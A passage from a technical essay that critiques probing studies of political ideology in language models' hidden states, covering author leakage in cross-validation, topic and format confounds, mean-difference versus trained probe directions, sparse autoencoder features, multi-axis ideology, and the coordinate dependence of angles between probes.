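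$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

because a guess about a blank tweet is right half the time, and a pair is a toss-up only when both of its tweets are blank. To hold accuracy down to 64.4%, about 71% of the tweets would have to be blank. But then no probe could get an AUC above 0.75. Blank tweets therefore can't account for most of the gap.

"Happy Festivus" is also an odd example of a tweet without a signal. It has no policy content, but anyone who knows which politician posts it every year can infer the party.

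### Recognising the author

A probe could learn to do the same if Paul's greeting from one year is in the training data and his greeting from another is in the test data. Tam used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. Tam doesn't say whether the split kept each author's tweets together. If it was an ordinary random split, almost every author has tweets in both the training and test data. Even if there were a thousand authors, each would have about 190 tweets on average, so a typical test tweet would have about 150 others by the same person in the training data.

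Members of Congress are easy to tell apart on Twitter. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, writes "wk" for "week" and "ppl" for "people", and tags his posts #cornwatch. Others name their state, their own bills or the colleagues they work with. With 4,096 weights and far fewer authors, a linear probe can assign nearly any set of authors to the right party, provided each author's tweets are recognisable from the hidden state.

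The remedy is to put all of an author's tweets in the same fold, though even that may not be enough. Mike Crapo and Jim Risch are both Republican senators from Idaho who tweet about their state, so a probe trained on Crapo's tweets could classify Risch's from mentions of Idaho alone. Holding out whole states would prevent this. Some tweets reveal the author's party however the data is split. In one, Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, refers to "my @SenateGOP colleagues".

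### Control tasks

One can also measure how much a probe gains from recognising authors, by adapting the random-label control that Belinkov reviews. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used it on probes for parts of speech. Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can predict the tags only by recognising the word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

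| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, can change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A curve of party AUC by layer could likewise partly reflect how easy it is to recognise authors at each depth.

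For the tweets, the control would assign each author a random party, label all of that author's posts with it, and retrain the probe on the same folds. An AUC near 0.5 would show that the original AUC of 0.935 did not come from recognizing authors. If the control's AUC were 0.85, much of the 0.935 could come from authorship.

A recent experiment on the same family of models used this design to test for a different confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes for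 Llama 3.1 8B beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUC, which is good evidence that they detected more than position.

Only half of this design works for authors. Shuffling party labels among one author's tweets changes nothing, since they all have the same label. Shuffling would work for topics, though. A researcher could shuffle party labels among the tweets about immigration, then among those about health care, and measure how far the AUC falls.

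Researchers disagree about what a high control score means. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a random task, so success on it measures the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after a probing method that had looked selective in other tests scored 74.48% on a random-tag task. If success depended only on the probe, it should manage the task with any representation, but a representation that makes words easy to recognise clearly helps. On this view, a high score on the author control would still undermine the party result, but it would also be partly evidence that Llama's hidden states carry information about who wrote a tweet.

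### Topic, format and opposition

Even if the probe did well on authors it had never been trained on, it might be relying on what the parties talk about. Republicans in the dataset tweet a lot about the border and inflation, and Democrats about voting rights. Choice of topic is a real part of party politics, so it is a reasonable basis for predicting party. But a probe that relied on it would misplace a Democrat who defends the administration's border policy, and its score wouldn't measure the position the tweet takes.

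One might hope that a probe would ignore topic if the position itself were easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it need not. Their result concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Unpenalised logistic regression tends towards the same solution when the classes are perfectly separable. A small example of my own devising would be out of place in their proof, but four tweets are enough to see the effect:

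| Tweet | Party | Position | Topic | Position + topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Republican | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Republican | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| C | Democrat | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| D | Democrat | −3 | 1 | −2 |

A probe that uses only position classifies all four tweets correctly, with a margin of 1. Topic alone does not predict party, because each party has one tweet on each topic. But topic happens to agree with party for A and C, the tweets nearest the boundary. The margin-maximising probe therefore gives topic the same weight as position, which moves A and C away from the boundary and raises the margin to about 1.41.

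Tam's tweets are not perfectly separable, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The usual pressure to use correlated features is stronger in that case, because training gives weight to any that improve the predictions.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows that a probe can respond to format instead of the property it is meant to detect. The paper used the same model, choice of token and kind of probe as Tam to test claims that language models represent whether they are being evaluated. Devbunova trained a probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. At layer 24, it flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the ordinary requests. But when a language model rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems, the probe flagged 94.5% of those too. It also missed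 every evaluation item written as casual conversation. The probe had evidently learned to detect layout. It wasn't relying on tone, since it flagged almost none of the ordinary requests rewritten in academic prose.

Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four combinations of context and format, so that format no longer predicted the label. False alarms on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the new probe correctly classified all the casual evaluation items. So the hidden states did contain something closer to the intended distinction, but the original probe could fit its training data without it. However, the casual evaluation items all came from a single dataset, and the test items came from the same sources as the training items, so the new probe may have learned to recognise the datasets.

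The political version would cross party with topic. The tweets already contain suitable pairs. In late 2021 Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington, promised that her party's spending bill would lower the cost of child care, and a few weeks later Capito attacked the same bill in a tweet about affordable child care. Grassley and Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, both wanted action on the cattle market. A probe that detects political positions should separate Murray from Capito but have trouble separating Grassley from Tester.

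A classifier that sees only the words would provide a baseline, as Garg's letter sequences did for place names. Tam reports no such baseline for the tweets. *Language and Ideology in Congress* (2011) describes a words-only classifier that predicted senators' ideological positions from their speeches with 92% accuracy. A senator's collected speeches contain far more evidence than one tweet, so Tam's results shouldn't be measured against that figure, but it does show how well vocabulary alone can predict ideology.

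Probes on hidden states can beat word-based classifiers when the words are misleading. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026), again on Llama 3.1 8B, predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests written with deceptive surface cues, they were right 79% of the time, while classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings all scored about 62%. Tweets that argue for one party's position in the other party's vocabulary would test the partisan direction in the same way.

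A probe may also detect whether a speaker's party is in government or opposition. In *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010) suspected that classifiers trained on parliamentary speeches respond to attack and defence more than to ideology. They proposed training on one parliament and testing on another in which the parties have swapped roles. Tam's tweets allow the same kind of test because they span the end of Obama's presidency, all of Trump's first term and two years of Biden's. If a probe trained on the Biden years had learned to treat attacks on the administration as a Republican trait, it would mislabel Democrats as Republicans, and Republicans as Democrats, in the Trump years.

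### What the gap between two directions means

Besides training probes, Tam tried a much simpler direction, the difference between the mean hidden states of Republican and Democratic tweets. At layer 18 this direction has an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers from the gap between this result and the trained probes that the partisan representation is multi-dimensional. That doesn't follow, because the same gap can appear when the signal has just one dimension.

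Take hidden states with two numbers. Let $s$ be a tweet's ideology, +1 or −1, and let $n$ be something unrelated to ideology, such as how heated the tweet is, with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. Suppose the hidden state is

$$h = (s + n,\; n)$$

The first number depends on both ideology and heat, and the second depends only on heat. If $n$ is either 2 or −2, there are four possible hidden states.

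| Ideology $s$ | Heat $n$ | Hidden state | Probe (1, −1) | Mean difference (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| +1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | −1 | −3 |

The probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the heat and leaves $s$. It separates the classes perfectly. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along the first number only, and its scores still contain all the heat. A calm tweet from the +1 side then scores below a heated one from the −1 side. If $n$ follows a bell curve instead, the AUC of the mean difference is

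$$P(1 + n_1 > -1 + n_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{4+4}}\right) \approx 0.76$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the heat of two random tweets and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Raising the variance of $n$ to about 6.2 brings the AUC down to 0.715, Tam's figure. Yet ideology in this example is a single number that enters the hidden state in a single place.

The probe's weights are also misleading, because they are equally large for both numbers even though the second, taken alone, carries no information about ideology. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same structure in brain recordings, where one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. In one variant of their example, the best classifier gives the heartbeat-only sensor twice the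 weight of the other.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they are a recipe for extracting the signal and suppressing everything else. What a researcher usually wants to interpret is the pattern, meaning how the recorded numbers change when the signal changes. For a set of filters $W$ that extracts the signals $\hat{s}$ from data $x$, they prove that the matching patterns are

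$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data, a table of how each pair of numbers varies together, and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the same for the extracted signals. With a single probe, $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is just the variance of the probe score. In the example that variance is 1, and the pattern is

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

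The correction gives the right answer, which is that ideology affects only the first number. The pattern also has the same direction as the difference between the class averages. This is because, as Haufe and colleagues show, the pattern for an ordinary least-squares probe is the covariance between the data and the label, and with two classes that covariance points along this difference.

Tam's mean-difference direction describes how Llama's hidden states shift, on average, between Democratic and Republican tweets. The probe direction is better for predicting party from a hidden state, because it also cancels variation that the parties share. The gap between 0.715 and 0.935 is evidence that they share a lot of it. This also affects steering, because adding the probe direction to a hidden state is not the same as reproducing the shift that a change of party would cause.

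Partisanship in Llama may still have several dimensions. Party could show up along one direction in tweets about abortion and another in tweets about taxes, and pooling the topics would average the two together. The difference between two pooled averages is always a single direction, so it can't show whether there are several. One could test this by computing the mean difference separately for each topic and comparing the directions.

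### Taking the direction apart

Tam then looked for the ingredients of the partisan direction with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to compress a hidden state into a short list of active features and rebuild it from that list. The rebuilt hidden state is

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the learned dictionary, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the encoder that computes the $z_i$, to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. The dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, but only a few may be active at once. The hope is that each feature will then correspond to something a person can recognise, which the individual numbers in a hidden state rarely do.

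Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, eight for each number in the hidden state. In the first attempts, Tam penalized feature activity, but more than 27,000 features were still active on an average tweet. Tam then switched to a design called TopK, which keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

A new logistic regression, trained on the features instead of the raw hidden states, shows how much partisan information the features retain. At layer 18 its AUC is 0.911, against 0.935 for the original probe. At the last layer both are about 0.94. Tam concludes that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle of the network and consolidates into fewer features later. That may be so, but the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the whole hidden state, which suggests another reason for the loss at layer 18. With only 64 features, it will mostly encode whatever varies most,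 which would be heat in the two-number example.

Five of the ten features with the largest regression weights are recognisably political. Tam identified them by reading the thirty tweets that activated each one most strongly.

| Feature | Party of the top 30 tweets | Content, in Tam's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration, censorship and energy |
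| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Voting rights and democracy |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | Opposition framing |
| 27872 | 29 Republican | Crime and inflation |
| 12677 | 28 Democratic | Social justice, abortion and guns |

Some of these readings come from Tam's follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which describes the inspection as "interpretive rather than automated". The labels are imprecise. The original paper labels feature 19268 as being about voting rights, while the follow-up labels it as being about progressive legislative advocacy. In the base version of Llama, feature 12677 also responds weakly to prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. Thirty tweets are less than 0.02% of the dataset, so a feature could be purely partisan in the tweets that activate it most strongly and much more mixed in the rest.

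The list is still the most direct evidence of what the probe picks up, and most of it reflects topic and opposition to the administration. Crime, inflation, voting rights and guns are each subjects that one party tweets about more than the other. Hirst and colleagues would have predicted the feature for attacks on the administration, since Republicans were in opposition under Biden. The features could also encode positions, because a tweet that attacks Biden's immigration policy raises a topic, opposes the administration and takes a position. Tam's follow-up also finds a Republican-leaning feature for formal, numbered writing, so format contributes too.

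Feature 7612 is unusual among the top ten because it responds to high-conflict rhetoric from either party, and its thirty strongest tweets split 16 to 14. Tam attributes its ranking to the variance of its activity. It may instead act like the second number in the worked example. If the features for partisan attacks also respond to hostility in general, the regression can remove that part of their signal by subtracting a feature that measures only hostility. Statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor variable, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) recommends the pattern formula to reduce its apparent importance. Tam could check this explanation by comparing the feature's average activity in Republican and Democratic tweets. If the averages are nearly equal, 7612 is in the top ten because it cancels the other features' response to general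 hostility.

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) suggests a more cautious policy of interpreting only a linear model's accuracy, not its weights. That would be too strict for the tweet probe, because the features give clues about confounds that an AUC cannot provide. But regression weight is a poor basis for choosing which features to read. Ranking them by the difference in average activity between the parties would exclude suppressors.

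### From party to ideology

Even a probe that passed all these tests would have been trained on a label with only two values. In the 2021 tweets, Elizabeth Warren and Kyrsten Sinema, who was then among the most conservative Democrats in the Senate, are both labeled Democrats. So is Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with them. Tam acknowledges that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets, and suggests exploring ideology next.

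The dataset includes the authors' handles, so an easy first step would be to average the probe scores of each member's tweets and compare the averages with DW-NOMINATE within each party. Kim and colleagues could have done the same for their lawmakers. Earlier work on text gives little reason to expect a close match. *The Congressional Classification Challenge* reports that classifiers easily predict party from political text, but that the classifiers' scores contain very little information about where legislators stand within their party.

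The likely reason is that such scores measure how partisan somebody sounds. A moderate who attacks the other side every day would score far from the centre, and a radical who posts mostly about local veterans' clinics and road grants would score near it.

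## Is one left–right axis enough?

A single left–right axis describes votes in the US Congress well but ordinary people's opinions poorly. A probe trained on left–right scores can't settle whether a language model has more than one political axis, because it returns a single number either way. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Yang and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for four kinds of political question, and Nourji extended the Congress experiment to the European Parliament. Both found political information that linear probes can read, but neither result establishes how many axes the models have, partly because the angle between two probe directions is hard to interpret.

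### How many dimensions do people's opinions have?

In the 1950s, an American's position on one political issue was usually little help in guessing their position on another. The political scientist Philip Converse reported this in 1964 and concluded that human psychology does little to make people consistently left-wing or right-wing. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) recounts that most political scientists came to agree. On this view, politicians bundle separate positions to attract broad coalitions, and people who follow politics learn which positions go together. Opinions do line up from left to right mainly among politically engaged Americans, and this alignment has grown.

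Some psychologists argue that cultural and economic conservatism should usually go together, because a need for security and certainty attracts people both to traditional morals and to the existing economic order. Malka and colleagues tested this with survey answers from 325,802 people in 99 nations, collected between 1989 and 2014. They paired three cultural measures (sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with two economic ones (social welfare and private ownership of business). The average correlation within nations was slightly negative for all six pairs, between −0.01 and −0.06. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7% to 21% of nations and significantly negative in 34% to 58%.

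Malka and colleagues describe the more common pattern as protection versus freedom. People at one end want the state to uphold traditional morals and guarantee incomes, while people at the other want it to do neither. This pattern tends to outweigh left–right in post-communist, poorer and more socially traditional countries, and among people who take little interest in politics. The correlations are tiny, and some measures rest on a single survey question. But random noise in the answers pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't explain why so many are negative.

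Some parties don't fit on a single left–right axis. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place European parties on an economic axis and a separate cultural one. France's National Front, which Hu and colleagues use as an example, has a far-right reputation but supports left-leaning economic policies. On a single axis, it would fall on the far right or nearer the centre, depending on how much weight cultural positions get.

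Politically engaged people presumably write most of the political text that language models learn from. A model's associations between issues may therefore be stronger than those of the public it is supposed to describe.

### One label gives one direction

The weights of a ridge regression have an exact formula. If $X$ is a table with one row of activations per training example and $y$ is the list of labels, both centred on zero, then

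$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The labels enter only once, as a multiplication. So if each label is a blend of an economic position $e$ and a cultural position $c$, with $y = \alpha e + \beta c$, the probe is the same blend of the two probes that a researcher would have got from $e$ and $c$ separately:

$$w_y = \alpha w_e + \beta w_c$$

When issues are weighted equally, two politicians with opposite mixtures of left and right views get the same middling label, and the same can happen to survey respondents. A probe that predicted these labels perfectly would score both politicians as centrists, even if the model fully represented their differences.

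A single probe can work on every kind of political question even if the model has no single left–right axis. The model might represent left and right along a different direction for each subject, as was possible with Tam's tweets. If there were four such directions, all at right angles, and each text activated only the one for its subject, a probe that added them up would classify every text correctly. Finding out how many axes there are requires separate labels for each candidate axis.

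### Four dimensions instead of one

Hu and colleagues took their dimensions from 8values, an online political quiz. They count one pole of each dimension as left and the other as right.

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World affairs, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
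| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

They collected 970 headlines on these topics from AllSides, a website that labels news by political leaning. For each headline, they told OpenAI's GPT-4o to play a left-leaning or right-leaning assistant that supports a particular concept, such as progressive taxes or deregulation, and to write a comment. This produced about 10,000 statements. They ran these through eight open-weight models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and recorded each layer's hidden state at the last token.

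They then derived directions by three methods. Their linear probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses a mean-difference direction, like the one Tam compared with trained probes. Representation engineering (RepE) pairs left and right statements on the same topic and takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. RepE doesn't optimize this direction to separate left from right, so it may have little to do with politics.

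| Llama 3 8B, accuracy at the best layer | Linear probe | CAA | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 98.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Diplomatic | 99.1% | 98.2% | 83.0% |
| Civil | 91.6% | 86.8% | 79.5% |
| Society | 96.5% | 87.1% | 80.8% |

Averaged over the four dimensions, the linear probes were right 92% to 96% of the time in all eight models. CAA's accuracy ranged from 64% to 92%, and RepE's from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 84%. In Llama 3 8B, the linear probes' accuracy starts to climb at about the fifth layer and is high from the middle layers on.

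The statements are easy to classify. GPT-4o wrote each one to represent a given side, so the statements presumably contain that side's stock arguments and vocabulary. Hu and colleagues also added the words "The leaning is" to the end of each statement before recording the hidden state. The probed model is then about to produce a label, so the probe may be picking up an answer the model has already computed.

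The civil dimension had the lowest probe accuracy in every model, possibly because its poles, liberty on the left and authority on the right, don't fit all of its topics. On guns, for example, the American left generally wants more restrictions and the right fewer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI answers, avoids this problem by defining the sides separately for each issue, as for or against a particular policy.

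### Are the four dimensions separate inside the model?

Hu and colleagues compared their four probes with a single left–right probe trained without separating the dimensions. The single probe did fairly well on held-out statements from the same dataset, which it could do by adding up four directions. Its accuracy dropped on statements based on the 8values questionnaire and an AllSides quiz, while Hu and colleagues report that the specialised probes stayed accurate.

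That comparison favours the specialised probes. Their training statements use concepts from 8values, and part of the test comes from the same quiz. In one version of the test, each specialised probe also classified only statements from its own dimension. In a second version, every probe classified all the statements. High accuracy in the second version would be evidence against separate dimensions, because an economic probe could classify statements about religion or free speech only by detecting something they share with statements about taxes.

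The main evidence for separate dimensions is the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity between the RepE directions for economic equality and civil authority fell from 0.85 at layer 8 to −0.17 at layer 28. (The chart's caption lists only civil and social concepts, so the paper's text may name the wrong pair.) Hu and colleagues regard the early overlap as a confound, since they class equality as left-wing and authority as right-wing. They conclude that the deeper layers separate the two concepts.

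Whether this is a confound depends on how one assumes political views are organized. Combining equality with authority resembles the protection end of the protection–freedom pattern, which Malka and colleagues found to be more common than the left–right one. The freedom end also appears in a plot of layer 20, where right-wing statements about markets overlap with left-wing statements about liberty. A model that grouped concepts this way would misrepresent American party politics but match the opinions of many voters elsewhere.

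Shared wording is another possible explanation. The preprint lists "regulation" as a keyword for both equality and authority, and a hidden state at layer 8 may reflect wording more than politics. The 0.85 figure also comes from RepE, the least accurate of the three methods.

Hu and colleagues' dataset makes it hard to tell separate axes from separate subjects. They assume that the dimensions don't overlap and assign each topic to only one. All of the economic statements, and none of the social ones, are about jobs, taxes or banking. The economic and social probes could therefore point in different directions just because people use different words to argue about banks and churches. A better dataset would include economic and cultural arguments about the same event.

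### From Congress to the European Parliament

Nourji's labels come from the European Parliament, where the political scientists Hix, Noury and Roland had found two axes by applying the NOMINATE method to roll-call votes. The first axis runs from left to right, and the second separates supporters of European integration from opponents. A communist and a nationalist who both oppose the European Union would be far apart on the first axis and close together on the second. Nourji trained probes only on the first, so the experiment tests whether the left–right axis carries over to another political system, not whether the models also represent attitudes to Europe.

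The labels cover 695 members from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004. Nourji kept the prompt from the Congress experiment, changing only the institution and the year, and again fitted a ridge regression to every attention head.

| Best head, Spearman correlation | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Three US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |

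The American figures cover the same years, so the age of the data can't explain the gap. The European correlations are low even compared with a crude predictor that only sorts members correctly into left and right. About 57% of the members have right-leaning scores, so such a predictor would reach 0.86, by the formula that gave the party list's correlation for Congress. The European probes also overfitted more. The best head's correlation was 0.08 to 0.17 higher on the training half than on the other half, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the recent Congress.

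Nourji suggests several possible reasons. English-language training data probably mentions members of the European Parliament less often than members of Congress, much of the text about them is in other languages, and the European left–right axis may not match the American one. Only the last reason bears on whether one axis is enough, since a model that barely recognises a Finnish or Portuguese member can't place them on any axis. Nourji proposes analysing each country separately. British members would be a good place to start, because most of the text about them is in English.

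Nourji also ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted each legislature's scores, to see whether the same heads do best for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.92 in Llama 3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen 2.5. By comparison, rankings from the political prompts and from the task of spelling names backwards had correlated at no more than 0.62. Nourji concludes that the models' political representations share some structure across the two legislatures.

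The similarity may be due in large part to the prompts. The two political prompts are nearly identical, while the name-spelling prompt differs in its wording and last token. The rankings could show where the model gathers information, political or not, about the person named in this particular prompt. Probing the same activations for something like the politician's year of birth would test this. If the ranking for birth years also correlated with the others at about 0.9, the similarity would be weak evidence about politics.

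Even if the shared heads are specifically political, the American and European probes could point in unrelated directions within the same head's output. Applying the American probe to European politicians without retraining would test more directly whether the heads represent the two legislatures in the same way, but Nourji does not report such a test.

### What an angle between two probes can show

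The training labels alone can make the economic and cultural probes nearly parallel, so a small angle between them doesn't by itself show that the model treats the two as one concept.

Suppose a model stores a politician's economic and cultural positions as two separate numbers, so that the hidden state is $(e, c)$. A researcher trains one probe for each position on 100 legislators, nearly all of whom are left-wing on both or right-wing on both.

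| Economic position | Cultural position | Legislators |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 49 |
| 1 | 1 | 49 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

Without the two exceptions, both probes would have the same labels and so would be identical, whatever the model contained. When the exceptions are included, the result depends on the strength of the ridge penalty.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Economic probe | Cultural probe | Cosine similarity |
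|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.21 |
| 10 | (0.62, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.62) | 0.83 |
| 100 | (0.35, 0.31) | (0.31, 0.35) | 0.99 |

Without a penalty, the two exceptions determine which number the probe uses. A penalty favors spreading the weight over both numbers, since they agree for 98 legislators out of 100. Random noise in the hidden states has the same effect, even with no penalty. So the same model and legislators can yield probes that are at right angles or almost parallel.

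The probes in the last row would look fine when tested on more legislators of the same kind, but they can misplace a politician with an unusual mix of views. The "economic" probe gives someone who is economically left-wing and culturally right-wing a score of −0.04, almost the centre, while it gives an ordinary left-winger −0.66.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes a similar point about language and gender. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also capture some of the representation of maleness.

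Correlations in the training text can also shape a model's representations. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks stored independent features almost at right angles but arranged correlated ones to reinforce each other. A small angle between economic and cultural conservatism could therefore be a real property of a model, learned because the two go together in its training text. The angle would then reflect the habits of the people who wrote that text, and might differ in a model trained mainly on text from another country.

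### The choice of coordinates

An angle also depends on how one measures it. Cosine similarity requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two directions to get a number. The usual rule multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Park and colleagues show that training gives no reason to prefer it. Take the last hidden state $x$ and the readout weights $w$ for a possible next token. For any invertible matrix $A$,

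$$(A^{-\top} w)\cdot(Ax) = w \cdot x$$

One could therefore transform every final hidden state by $A$ and every set of readout weights by $A^{-\top}$, the transposed inverse, and the model would give exactly the same probabilities. The angles would change, however. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two probes with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles. If we change coordinates by adding the second coordinate to the first, the probes must become $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ to give the same scores, which puts them 135 degrees apart. Two steering directions that start with the same numbers become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, only 45 degrees apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering directions are both lists of numbers but follow different rules when the coordinates change. They add that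 a penalty on squared weights ties a probe to one particular set of coordinates.

Where in the network the researcher takes the activations matters too. Yao and colleagues prove that angles between the vectors heads use to decide which tokens to attend to are not properties of what the model computes. A similar argument applies to the head outputs $x_{\ell,k}$ in Kim and colleagues' and Nourji's experiments. With $Q_{\ell,k}$ again as the matrix that converts them for the residual stream,

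$$Q_{\ell,k}\,x_{\ell,k} = (Q_{\ell,k}A^{-1})(A\,x_{\ell,k})$$

so the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. Angles between full hidden states in the middle layers, like those Hu and colleagues report, escape this particular objection.

Park and colleagues' remedy is a causal inner product, which puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as language and gender can. They estimate it from how the readout weights vary across the vocabulary. For political axes, this comes close to assuming the answer. A text can combine any economic position with any cultural one, so by this criterion the two should be at right angles before anything is measured.

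Right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes Park and colleagues' interpretation of their results, and Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016. Hu and colleagues' −0.17 is about ten times that size. But hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so chance alone could produce larger values for real probes than for random directions.

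A wide angle between two probes' directions doesn't prove that they detect different concepts. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to recognise rhetorical questions in two datasets, one from Twitter and one from Reddit. Within a dataset, the mean-difference direction and the trained probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, although they used the same labels and training texts. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the other, with an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8, but probes from different datasets often shared less than a fifth of their top-ranked examples when applied to the same texts. Some responded to a sarcastic stance running through a long argument, and others to the grammar of a single question. The same could happen with "conservative" if one probe learned it from speeches about taxes and another from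 sermons.

The angle between an economic probe and a cultural probe is more informative when the two labels are uncorrelated in the training data. Such a dataset would contain equal numbers of texts for each combination of economic and cultural positions, on the same subjects and in the same style. Neither probe would then predict its own label better by using information about the other. Comparing their angle with the angle between two economic probes trained on different halves of the data would show how much of it is due to noise.

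A researcher could also avoid angles by testing whether the economic probe's score changes when only a text's cultural position changes. The result doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them changes the probe and the hidden states together and leaves each text's score the same. The texts would not be hard to get, since GPT-4o can write a speech for a nationalist who wants higher taxes on the rich as easily as one for a typical Democrat.

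## How closely does the structure match human ideological space?

In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) conclude that language models organise political ideology along structures that are "partially—but not fully—aligned with human ideological space". They base this on plots of hidden states, a table of wrong answers, and a small probe that corrects the answers, but they don't measure how closely the models' structures match human ideological space. Their results suggest that hidden states contain information about a tweet's political label that the models' answers don't reflect. But some of the mismatch comes from their dataset, which defines left and right in an unusual way.

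### What left and right mean in MITweet

*Ideology Takes Multiple Looks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced MITweet, a dataset of 12,594 English tweets on 14 contested topics, such as abortion, the war in Ukraine and Black Lives Matter. The paper divides ideology into twelve facets, each with its own left and right pole. For each tweet, annotators picked the facets it related to and labelled it left, centre or right on each. "Centre" means a centrist position, and a tweet that takes no position on a facet counts as unrelated to it.

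| Facet | Left pole | Right pole | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political regime | Socialism | Capitalism | 39 | 14 | 59 |
| State structure | Centralism | Federalism | 67 | 88 | 136 |
| Economic orientation | Command economy | Market economy | 294 | 297 | 168 |
| Economic equality | Equal outcomes | Equal opportunity | 520 | 119 | 33 |
| Ethical pursuit | Ethical liberalism | Ethical conservatism | 1,976 | 465 | 494 |
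| Church and state | Separate | United | 33 | 17 | 18 |
| Cultural value | Collectivism | Individualism | 95 | 11 | 48 |
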